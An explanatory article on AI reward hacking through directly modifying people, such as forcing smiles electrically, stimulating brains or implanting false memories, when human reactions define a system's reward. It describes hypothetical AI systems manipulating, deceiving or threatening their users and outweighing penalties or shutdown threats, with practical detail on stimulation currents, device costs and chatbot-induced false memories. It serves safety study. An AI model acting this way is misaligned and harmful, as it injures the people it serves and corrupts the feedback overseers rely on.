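# Reward hacking by modifying people: when human feedback defines an AI system's reward

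## How human reactions become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a number, called its reward, over time. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a program that computes a suitable reward, so developers rely on people's reactions instead. The reward goes up when someone gives a high rating, smiles, reports satisfaction or shows a certain pattern in a brain recording. Any reaction used to compute the reward is a human signal. A system can raise this signal by doing what the person wanted, but in principle it can also do so by changing the person, for instance by forcing a facial expression, stimulating the brain or altering memories.

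Suppose a household assistant cooks, cleans and keeps its owner's calendar. A camera films the living room and kitchen, and software marks every video frame in which the owner is smiling. Each hour, the assistant receives a reward equal to the share of frames with a smile, so 90 smiling frames out of 1,000 give a reward of 0.09. The rule that turns the video into that number is the reward function. An engineer wrote this one by hand. If the engineer had instead asked owners to rate a few hundred evenings and trained a neural network to predict their ratings, the network would be a reward model, which is a reward function learned from people's judgements.

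The engineer wants a home that runs well and an owner who is better off for it. The smile count is a stand-in for that intended task, and the assistant can raise the count without doing the task. It might play slapstick clips all evening while the dinner burns, or prop a photograph of the smiling owner in front of the lens. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, defines reward hacking as optimising a misspecified objective without doing the intended task. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by Byrnes, uses a well-known case from the video game Coast Runners as an illustration. The designers wanted a boat to follow the race course, but the trained system collected points by spinning in circles while on fire.

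### The chain from circumstances to number

Five links connect the assistant's work to its reward:

1. Circumstances: dinner is on the table and the flat is clean.
2. Experience: the owner feels content.
3. Expression or report: the owner smiles, or says that the evening was pleasant.
4. Sensor: the camera records the face and the software detects a smile.
5. Number: the reward function adds the frame to the hourly share.

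A smile count seems like a reasonable measure because, in ordinary life, each link tends to cause the next. But the designer cares about the first two links, and the reward depends directly on the last. A smile without contentment adds as much to the hourly share as a sincere one, and contentment that doesn't show on the owner's face, perhaps because the owner is absorbed in a book, adds nothing.

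The reward still depends on a person's reaction when a deliberate verdict replaces the camera. Ward and colleagues point out that people must observe a system's behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can influence them first. Their example is a social media feed that learns from "likes". A user reads a post before pressing the button, so the post can affect the mood in which they judge it.

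### Ratings, faces and brain recordings

The most familiar use of a human signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models such as the ones behind chatbots. In its common form the system produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers train a reward model to assign each answer a score r, chosen so that the scores reproduce the choices people made. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

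P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two answers have equal scores, each is predicted to win half the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is predicted to win about 88 percent of the time. In the last step, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They may then collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

A reward model is useful because people need to supply only a limited number of judgements, which the model extends to millions of answers that no person will read. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this two-stage design in 2017, training a network to predict people's button presses and then using its predictions to train a second system. The rater, though, sees only the text on the screen. Ward and colleagues note that a summary can earn a good rating by sounding credible even if it omits the key points.

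Pressing buttons takes effort and attention, so some researchers have looked for signals that people give off anyway. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, imagined a home assistant that detects an angry or frustrated tone of voice and learns not to repeat whatever provoked it. The experiment itself used a neural network that draws simple sketches. Volunteers looked at the sketches while a program detected their facial expressions through their webcams. A pilot with seven people gave some evidence that expressions are a useful signal. Higher ratings went with contentment (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and amusement (0.55), while lower ratings went with sadness and frowning concentration.

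The team then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. One network learned to predict a person's expression from the sketch's internal code, and another learned to shift the code towards sketches with better predicted reactions. The method has the same form as reinforcement learning, although it is not strictly reinforcement learning, because training raises a score that comes from a model of human reactions. In blind comparisons, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. The new cats, for example, had larger, smiling faces with whiskers.

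Some smiles in the same experiment had little to do with the drawings. Some volunteers smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces in the webcam feed, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions also drifted as people saw more sketches. With so little data, such smiles are noise that averaging can partly remove. Even so, Jaques and colleagues expected the approach to improve safety, because a system motivated by the satisfaction people express should be less likely to act against their interests.

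In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could infer a reward from people's faces when they weren't trying to teach it. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 point for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that the study was recording their reactions. A neural network learned to infer from their facial movements and head motion which kind of event had just happened.

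In a live trial with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to infer which objects were worth hitting, and it did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions. The trained network could also rank clips of a robot arm sorting rubbish, a task it had not been trained on. Cui and colleagues describe the live trial as preliminary. Their results show that faces carry usable information about reward, but not that anyone can read a particular face reliably. They note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

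Earlier systems had also used facial expressions as teaching signals. A tutoring robot from 2016 drew its reward from children's apparent mood and engagement. That same year, Vivek Veeriah, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton proposed a method in which the system estimates how well things are going using only the user's facial expressions and its own actions. Sutton also co-authored a far more ambitious plan, discussed below.

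Brain recordings seem to offer a way around the expression link. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called the error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is attractive as a substitute for reward because it is automatic and involuntary, so a system can collect feedback without interrupting anyone. Another motive is accessibility. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods relying on speech, gesture or facial movement can exclude people with motor or speech impairments.

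Their own study used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. The data came from 21 people who had either watched a robot pick up and place an object or steered it themselves. The researchers trained a decoder to predict from the recordings whether the robot's latest action was good, then used its predictions to train a simulated robot. Adding the predictions to the reward made little or no difference. Adding them to the system's running estimates of how much future reward each action would bring helped. Using them to decide which past attempts to train on more often also helped, but less.

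Measuring reactions in the brain still left the meaning of the signal uncertain. The decoder was trained on labels for how close the robot's action was to optimal, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what participants thought of the action. The training also used old recordings, so the robot could not affect a live person's reactions.

### Two proposals for general systems

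These experiments all involve narrow tasks, such as drawing a cat or moving a block. Other authors have wanted human reactions to guide machines with a much broader scope.

Bill Hibbard, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, arrived at the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) by considering Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. He thought laws were the wrong tool because they are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he did not want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning, however, already needs values to reinforce some behaviours over others. In animals, those values include food and the avoidance of pain. Hibbard wanted the machine's basic value to be love for all humans.

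In Hibbard's method, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. In present-day terms, the first stage trains a reward function and the second freezes it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values, perhaps alongside measures such as health and wealth.

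This looked better than a rulebook because nobody has to list in advance everything that makes a life go well. The people living those lives show it, and a machine that learns can respond to situations its makers never thought of. Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention where it is needed. He also insisted that the machines have no values in their own interest. Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about whether such a machine would pursue happiness or only its outward signs. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes extensively from their dispute.

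The more recent plan comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton object that current language models get their rewards mostly from "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather use "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment that result from the system's actions. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from a student's exam results.

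People can also supply grounded signals. In the essay's examples, a user reports whether a cake was tasty, how tiring the exercise was or how much a headache hurts. Unlike an expert who rates a cake after only reading the recipe, the user reports after eating it. In the household case, the reward arrives only after the owner's evening has happened.

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single signal of this kind would make a general assistant that people could steer, so they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. The network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user's goal is "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps. The user reports how satisfied they are as the work proceeds, and those reports adjust how the network selects and weighs the signals.

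The essay describes this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the system learns to increase the current combination of grounded signals. At the upper level, the combination changes so that the resulting behaviour leads to better user feedback. A footnote adds that the user's feedback can be seen as the system's overall objective, with the heart rates and step counts as a detailed intermediate reward that helps achieve it.

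The approach is attractive partly, again, because a small amount of human feedback directs a large amount of learning from sensors. The larger claim is that this feedback can correct mistakes. If a system begins to pursue some signal to a harmful extreme, people show concern, and their concern changes the reward function before the damage grows. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming those goals. They also say that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and Byrnes argues that the plan would fail. Sutton has continued in this direction by co-founding a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

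A person's reactions have more power over the reward in Silver and Sutton's design than in Hibbard's. Once Hibbard's engineers have hard-wired the recogniser, a smile is an input to a fixed rule and can't change what the rule counts as happiness. In Silver and Sutton's design, a report of satisfaction can also change the rule, and therefore the reward for everything the system does afterwards.

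## What counts as modifying a person, and what is physically possible

The household assistant can collect more frames of its owner smiling by cooking a better dinner. With the right equipment, it could also do so by passing an electric current through her cheeks. Five links lead to the reward: circumstances, experience, expression or report, sensor, and number. Dinner acts on the first link, and the owner smiles only if she enjoys the meal. The current acts on the third, so she smiles even if dinner is bad or there is no dinner.

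Direct modification means changing a person's body, brain or memory, rather than her circumstances, so that the human signal rises without the improvement that the designers or users wanted it to track. A change can count whether or not she feels better. An electric current in the cheek might make a miserable person smile, while a current in the brain might make someone truly content in a filthy flat. Both count, because the assistant hasn't done its intended task in either case.

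### Where the boundaries lie

The assistant has other ways to earn reward without doing its job. It could hold a photograph of the smiling owner in front of the camera, or rewrite the program that counts the frames. These tricks act on the camera and the count, so they would work even if the owner were away. An engineer could find the fault by inspecting the camera and the code, but the same inspection would find nothing wrong after direct modification, because the camera is filming a real face and the program is counting correctly.

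Threats do involve the owner. If the assistant refuses to unlock the front door until she smiles, she will probably smile, but deliberately, knowing that the smile doesn't show how she feels. Her opinion of the evening hasn't changed, and she would tell it to anyone who asked once she was safe.

Deception goes further, because it changes what she believes. If the assistant falsely claims to have paid the electricity bill, she may smile with relief. But she formed the belief in the ordinary way, from what she heard, and checking her bank account would correct it. Ordinary persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh and reject, for example that a plainer dinner would be better for her blood pressure.

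These distinctions rest on how far the effect depends on the person's own judgement. They can't rest on whether the brain changes, since every conversation changes the brain a little. An argument raises the reward only if it convinces the owner, whereas a current moves her cheek no matter what she thinks. Some cases fall in between. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. If that is true, the algorithms work through posts that users choose to read, but users don't weigh a change of mood as they would an argument.

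The word "wireheading", which means taking direct control of a reward signal, adds to the confusion because writers apply it to animals, people and machines. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes an early case in a machine. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule did nothing except search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of those that had proposed them. This earned it a very high rating without changing any person's body or mind.

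Yampolskiy lists manipulating people, psychologically or physically, as a separate way machines might raise their reward. A machine might leave people "perfectly happy with the universe as it is" and collect reward for their happiness without doing any difficult work. It would take over a person's reward signal to raise its own. Direct modification includes this kind of manipulation but not Eurisko's parasitic rule.

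People also talk loosely about an AI "hacking" a human. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, separated three meanings in a short note called *Hacking humans*:

- The AI convinces, tricks or forces the person to do a specific action.
- It changes the person's values, so that she prefers certain outcomes.
- It overwhelms her independence completely, turning her into a weak subagent of the AI.

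Armstrong added that different systems are vulnerable to different levels of hacking. Hacking the smile counter, for instance, takes only a facial movement. A system that tried to learn what its owner wants from life would be harder to exploit, and changing the owner's values might be the only way to get the answer that earns the highest reward.

Armstrong's meanings differ in how much control the AI gains over the person. Direct modification can give it very little control. A forced smile is hardly the owner's own action, and if she misremembers one evening as pleasant, her rating of that evening goes up but her values and independence don't change.

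### Input tampering and feedback tampering

Direct modification is a kind of reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between influencing the reward function and influencing the information it receives. Changing a person can do either, depending on how the designers use her reactions.

Suppose the engineer writes the smile counter by hand and never changes it. The owner's face is then part of the route by which information about the home reaches a fixed function, and forcing a smile corrupts that information. This is input tampering. Everitt and colleagues write the function's observation as

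O = O(S; Θ),

where S stands for the features of the world that matter to the task, and Θ for whatever determines how those features show up in the observation. In the household case, S includes whether the owner is content with her home. Θ includes her facial muscles, which normally turn contentment into a smile. A current through the cheek leaves S alone and changes Θ.

Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by how the observation relates to the features that matter, not to the world as a whole. The information can therefore be corrupt even when the camera shows the face exactly as it is, just as it can when the camera accurately shows a picture placed in front of it. They allow for some harmless variation, such as the change of view when a robot turns its head. A system tampers when it pushes the relationship between observation and features outside the range that the designers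 intended.

They illustrate the problem with a small grid world where a program can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds the program observes there, and its view covers only four squares at a time. By stepping on a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its own view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Once it has covered all four squares with fakes, it can walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

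The effect is different when people's reactions train the reward function or update it. A system that influences those reactions is then changing the rule by which it will earn its future reward, which is feedback tampering. In another version of the grid world, the reward is

(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

The user wants a weight of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out wrong, favouring rocks, and a visit to the user corrects them. But the program can avoid the user and step on squares that flip the weights. If it sets both weights to +1 and delivers one diamond and two rocks, it receives a reward of 3, although the delivery is worth −1 under the weights the user wants.

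Changing a real person's memory could have an effect similar to that of a square that flips preferences. Suppose the assistant somehow makes the owner remember last night's burnt dinner as delicious, and she rates the evening 9 out of 10. If a fixed rule turns each rating into a reward, the assistant gets one high reward. If her ratings train a reward model, the model may learn to give high scores to burnt dinners, including ones that nobody has rated. In Silver and Sutton's design, one false report of satisfaction could cause both problems.

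### Moving the face

Researchers have already changed faces, brains and memories in ways that would raise a human feedback signal, or come close to doing so. None of the older experiments involved an AI system seeking reward, and people decided where to put the electrodes and when to switch them on. In the recent experiments with chatbots and edited images, researchers chose the falsehoods. This work is evidence about whether such changes are possible, but not about whether a trained system would attempt them.

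The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that paralyses human faces into permanent smiles is hypothetical, but electric currents can force a person to smile. The French physiologist Duchenne de Boulogne used them to produce facial expressions in the nineteenth century. *Application of facial neuromuscular electrical stimulation (fNMES) in psychophysiological research* (Efthimiou, Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues, 2023) reviews the modern technique. An operator sticks two electrodes to the skin over a facial muscle. If the current is strong enough, it triggers the nerve that serves the muscle, and the muscle contracts. For a smile, the main target is the zygomaticus major, which pulls the corners of the mouth up and back.

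The equipment is easy to obtain. A simple handheld unit costs about £30 to £100 and can usually stimulate two areas of the face, while a stimulator that a computer can control precisely costs about £7,000 per muscle. In one experiment that Efthimiou and colleagues describe, the cheek visibly contracted at 4 milliamperes, and participants reported no discomfort until 7 milliamperes. In their own data, however, 58 people who received five seconds of stimulation to the smile muscle rated their discomfort at 34 out of 100 on average, with large differences between them. The most common side effect is irritated skin, and in extreme cases the heat can cause burns.

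Electrically stimulating the muscles that produce a smile raises any count of smiles. The person feels a tingling and perhaps some discomfort, so she knows that something other than amusement is moving her mouth. Researchers can also stimulate the orbicularis oculi, a muscle around the eye that lifts the cheeks and is more specific to genuine smiles, so a stricter detector that looked for its movement could also register a false smile. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest filming the participant and using software that recognises facial movements to check the position of the electrodes. A laboratory that did this would be using a smile stimulator and a smile detector together, though a person would still adjust the current.

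The smile may also affect the person's mood. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, signals from the facial muscles to the brain can produce or alter emotions. Efthimiou, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported in *Smiling and Frowning Induced by Facial Neuromuscular Electrical Stimulation* that electrically induced smiles and frowns changed what people felt. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the movements were small and involved only a few muscles around the mouth. The researchers thought that stronger expressions might have had stronger effects.

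Forced smiles can also change how people judge other people's faces. In *Zygomaticus activation through facial neuromuscular electrical stimulation (fNMES) induces happiness perception* (Efthimiou, Baker and colleagues, 2024), 47 people classified ambiguous faces as happy or sad. On half of the trials, a computer made them smile weakly for half a second, and they were more likely to call the face happy. *Smiling muscle stimulation alters neural processing during emotional face comparison* (Baker, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extended the work to comparisons between faces, with 53 participants. If a person's ratings feed a reward, a change in her face could in principle affect those ratings as well as the smile count.

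Electrical stimulation can reliably move a person's mouth, but any effect on their happiness is probably modest. *FaReWell Depression* (2026), a trial of facial physiotherapy, notes that facial feedback effects tend to be small and to vary between experiments, although a study of almost 4,000 people at 19 sites supported the facial feedback hypothesis. There is also little research on electrically forced smiles. Of the 136 studies of facial stimulation in the 2023 review, only three set out to influence mood or emotion.

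### Stimulating the brain

Electrodes in the brain can affect experience more strongly. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner showed that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into certain areas of their brains. Yampolskiy describes the rats as pressing without rest, crossing an electrified grid to reach the lever and losing all interest in food, water and sleep until they died, though the grid and the starvation come from later experiments. The basic result has held up, and current to the right area can compete with an animal's strongest needs.

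The rats' lever presses, a behavioural signal, rose, but what the rats felt is less clear, because an animal may work hard for something without enjoying it. A human case shows how much behaviour and feeling can differ. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at the worst stage she used it throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

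A system that measured the patient's approval by how often she turned the dial would have recorded strong approval, even though what she told her family sometimes indicated the opposite. The case is also unusual because she operated the device herself. Like the rats, she was taking control of her own reward signal. For this to be direct modification, an AI system would have to operate the dial and receive its own reward based on her reactions.

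Itzhak Fried and colleagues came closer to that arrangement in 1998, with a doctor in control. They were mapping the brain of a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy before possible surgery. When they stimulated a small area of her left frontal cortex, she smiled at low currents and laughed at higher ones. She also felt amused, and each time she attributed her laughter to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture or the people in the room.

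The stimulation made the patient both feel merriment and show it on her face, and she sincerely gave a false explanation for it. Asking her whether she was really amused would not have exposed the stimulation, because she was. An observer would have had to know that the current was on. Brain stimulation is therefore harder to detect from a person's reactions than a forced smile, which the person can at least report as strange.

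All of these methods required surgery, so a household assistant could hardly use them unnoticed. But some patients already live with computer-controlled implants. A closed-loop stimulator measures brain activity and uses the measurements to determine when to deliver current. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on such a device for a woman with severe depression. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that accompanied her worst symptoms, and programmed the implant to stimulate another region whenever the pattern appeared. In 2025, the US regulator approved a Medtronic system that automatically adjusts stimulation for people with Parkinson's disease.

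These devices have a sensor and a way to act on the brain in the same loop, the physical arrangement that direct modification would need. Clinicians choose the pattern, the site of stimulation and the limits on the current, rather than letting the device search freely for whatever raises a number. If a designer replaced those rules with a reward for reported mood and let the system learn its own stimulation policy, the result would be closer to the household assistant with electrodes.

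### Changing memories

Human feedback often comes after the event. The owner rates the evening the next morning, so the assistant could raise her rating by changing what she remembers. Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues showed in 2013 that direct stimulation of the brain can create a false memory in mice. They let a mouse explore a harmless box and made the brain cells that were active during that time sensitive to light. Later, in a different box, they used light to switch those cells on while giving the mouse electric shocks. When the mouse returned to the first box, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there.

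That method needs genetic engineering and an optical fibre in the brain, but words and pictures can also change human memory. Psychologists have led people to falsely remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, succeeding with 25 percent of participants in the original experiment and 35 percent in a larger replication. An analysis of eight studies with 423 participants put the rate for implanted memories at about 30 percent. Human experimenters usually built trust and planned the interviews in these studies. Chatbots and image editors could do some of that work cheaply and for many people at once.

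In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. The control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained false information. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

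Some participants answered these questions in a written survey, and others typed their answers to what they believed was a police chatbot. One version of the chatbot only asked the listed questions. The other used a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. If someone accepted the false detail about the car, this version confirmed the mistake, added plausible details and praised the person's attention. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group misremembered.

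| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that reinforced answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was in theirs. The false memories lasted, but after a week the difference between the groups had fallen from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group was making more mistakes by then. The result still matters for the household case, because a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes can affect what someone reports days later.

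Images can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set. Each group's second set contained either the same photographs, versions in which an AI tool had altered 12 of them, or short AI-generated videos made from the originals or from the altered versions. One edit changed a woman's expression, and others added a military vehicle or removed signs of melting ice. The researchers then asked them about the original photographs.

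People who saw the unaltered photographs a second time gave an average of 2.3 false answers to 12 questions. Those who saw the edited images averaged 3.8, and those who saw videos made from the edited images averaged 4.6, about twice the control level. Labelling the pictures as AI-enhanced did not prevent the effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also discuss making such edits deliberately, such as turning a gloomy day sunny to give someone a more comforting memory. An assistant that brightened the photographs of a bad evening before asking for a rating would be using the same method.

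Many of the same researchers then compared chatbots with ordinary text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some afterwards read a misleading summary or discussed the article with a misleading chatbot. The chatbot produced significantly more false recollections than the summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that participants took the test immediately and that the article had no particular personal relevance to them.

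That limitation affects all three experiments. An owner's memory of her own dinner last night may be harder to change than her memory of a stranger's photograph. The shopping mall studies suggest that personal memories are also vulnerable, but they concern childhood, which people remember poorly. The three experiments also tested only memory, so they don't show whether a happier false memory would lead to a higher satisfaction rating, though that is plausible.

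The person may not notice anything unusual. She has no tingling cheek or scar, and she may be confident in what she remembers. Direct modification comes closest to deception here, since a misleading question reaches the brain through the eyes and ears like any other lie. But someone who merely believes a false claim about the dinner can still compare it with her own memory. Once the memory itself has changed, she will use it as evidence, and a true account may seem wrong to her.

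### Treatments, sedatives and meditation

Some useful systems are meant to change a person. Electrical stimulation of the smile muscles, for example, is an experimental treatment for depression. In the pilot study *Functional electrical stimulation of the facial muscles to improve symptoms*, patients had hour-long sessions three times a week, with electrodes on the muscles of the cheeks and eyes. If the treatment works, the patient reports a better mood even though her job, family and home haven't changed. This looks like direct modification, but the patient and her doctor want her mood to improve, so a device that improves it has done its intended task.

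Doctors often measure depression with a rating scale that they fill in after an interview. If the same stimulator were rewarded for better scores, it might cheat by forcing the patient to smile during the interview without relieving the depression. The doctor would have difficulty telling this apart from a real improvement.

It was also hard to tell from the pilot what had helped, because the patients were trying to smile and watching comedy videos during the sessions. *Functional electrical stimulation for major depressive disorder* (2026) describes a planned trial that should do better. It will compare 20 sessions of real stimulation with 20 sham sessions and follow the patients for up to four weeks afterwards. If only the patients who received real stimulation are still better weeks after treatment ends, a momentary smile can't explain the result.

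An injection of botulinum toxin can paralyse the muscles that produce a frown, and several randomised trials have found that this eases the symptoms of depression. The injection is a treatment for a patient who wants relief, but an assistant whose reward falls whenever its owner frowns could use it to stop the camera from recording her annoyance. The same injection could do both, if it made her feel somewhat better and also hid her annoyance that the assistant had neglected the house.

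Whether giving someone a sedative counts as direct modification can depend on whether she asked for it. Suppose the owner asks the assistant for one of the sleeping pills her doctor has prescribed. She sleeps well and gives a high rating in the morning. The pill has changed her brain, but sleep was the improvement she wanted. Suppose instead that she has been complaining about a broken boiler, and the assistant slips the same pill into her tea. She stops complaining, but the boiler stays broken. Only this second case is direct modification, even though the drug, the dose and the rise in reward could be the same in both. A request would count for less if the assistant had first changed what she wants, because the assistant might then have caused the request.

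Teaching the owner to meditate also changes her brain and mood without changing her circumstances. If she asked to become calmer, the lessons are the intended task. But if she asked for a clean kitchen and the assistant teaches her to mind the dirt less, that is reward hacking, since her ratings may rise while the kitchen stays dirty. Even then, the lessons are closer to persuasion than to stimulating her brain with an electrode, because she has to practise for weeks, can judge whether the exercises help, and can stop at any time and point out that the kitchen is still dirty.

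## Why a system that maximises reward could prefer to modify the person

Even if an AI system could force a smile or distort a memory, it would need a reason to do so. The argument that it might have one rests on five premises:

1. The system's reward depends on a human signal.
2. The system can affect the person who produces the signal.
3. Some modification of the person yields more signal than the intended task does.
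4. The system can find that modification and carry it out.
5. The system chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward.

If all five premises hold, the system will choose something that earns more reward over the intended task. Ranking its options by expected reward is enough to cause this, without any hostility towards the person. The premises don't imply that modifying the person is the best way to cheat, since the household assistant might earn even more reward by taping a photograph over the camera lens. Directly modifying the owner becomes more likely when the engineers have secured the camera and the code, because they can't secure the owner's face in the same way.

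### Signal, access and room for improvement

The household assistant's reward depends entirely on a human signal, but in other designs only part of the reward does. If smiles made up a tenth of the reward and the rest came from an oven thermometer and a dust sensor, even a permanent smile could add at most a tenth of the maximum reward.

Whether a system can influence the person who rates it depends partly on when she gives her ratings. While a chatbot trains against a frozen reward model, nobody reads its answers, so nothing it writes can change a rater's mind. It can influence raters again when developers collect new ratings from people who have been talking to it. Everitt and colleagues analyse systems that learn while acting in the same world that produces their reward. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to systems that gather data first and learn later, but they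 leave the details to future work.

The system must also be able to gain reward by modifying the person. Everitt and colleagues note one exception to their argument, which is that a system has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every situation. Human signals rarely do that. Even a very happy person doesn't smile all day, so a system rewarded for smiles would miss much of the possible reward if it only did honest work.

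### A ten-step example

Suppose improving the owner's life earns the assistant 0.35 per step, where a step might be a day. Modifying her takes two steps of preparation, during which the housework suffers and the reward drops to 0.2 per step. From the third step on, the modification holds her signal at the maximum of 1.0. These invented numbers show how a plan that earns less reward at first can earn more in total.

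| Steps completed | Total from improving her life | Total from modifying her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 8.40 |

By the third step, modifying the owner has earned more total reward than honest work. An assistant would therefore modify her if it planned three or more steps ahead, but not if it planned only one or two.

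The designers might try to deter the assistant with a penalty. Over ten steps, modification yields 8.4 − 3.5 = 4.9 more reward, so the expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is applied) must exceed 4.9. If the designers would catch only one attempt in ten, the penalty must exceed 49.

A longer horizon raises the price. For a horizon of H steps, where H is at least 2, the advantage of modification is

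0.4 + (H − 2) − 0.35H = 0.65H − 1.6.

That comes to 63.4 over 100 steps and 648.4 over 1,000. A penalty that deters a system planning a week ahead may have little effect on one planning three years ahead.

Switching the assistant off is a different kind of penalty, because the assistant loses more reward the further ahead it plans. Suppose it gets no reward from the third step onwards if its attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected total over ten steps is 0.4 + 8q, which exceeds the 3.5 it would get without an attempt when q is above about 0.39. Over 100 steps the threshold is about 0.35. The threat of shutdown would therefore deter an assistant that expected to succeed one time in three, but not one that expected to succeed half the time.

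The planning horizon matters here because of the preparation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that when a system can control its signal without any preparation, doing so earns more than honest work, even if the system ignores the future completely. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always yields 1 and is always available, and that honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. Each step of honest work then gives up at least 1 − r, and the system can't make up the loss later because no step pays more than 1.

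Real methods of modifying people seldom meet those assumptions. Fitting electrodes takes time, implanting false memories takes at least a conversation, and either may fail. Whether the assistant gains from such methods depends on its time horizon and their chance of success.

### Tracing the path through the owner

Numbers like these are hard to obtain for a real system. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find where an incentive could arise before anyone has measured its size. In these diagrams, squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for features of the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

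In the household case, one can follow the solid arrows from the assistant's action to its reward by two routes:

- action → state of the home → owner's contentment → smile → reward
- action → owner's facial muscles → smile → reward

The designers want the assistant to earn its reward through the state of the home. But it could also earn the reward by moving the person's facial muscles directly, so it may have a reason to force a smile.

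Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Changing the owner's face can meet both conditions only if her face lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. If the engineer replaced the smile counter with an oven thermometer, and the owner never touched the oven, no such path would pass through her face. The engineer would then know that the assistant couldn't increase its reward by forcing a smile, however capable it became.

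An arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another, so a path doesn't prove that the reason exists. In practice, the effect may be zero or negative. For example, the current might produce a grimace that the software doesn't count. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement learning system "may have an instrumental goal" to change the reward function (their Claim 1). They also use "may" in a separate claim about corrupting the information that the function receives. Showing that a system does have such a goal requires figures for the rewards, as in the ten-step example.

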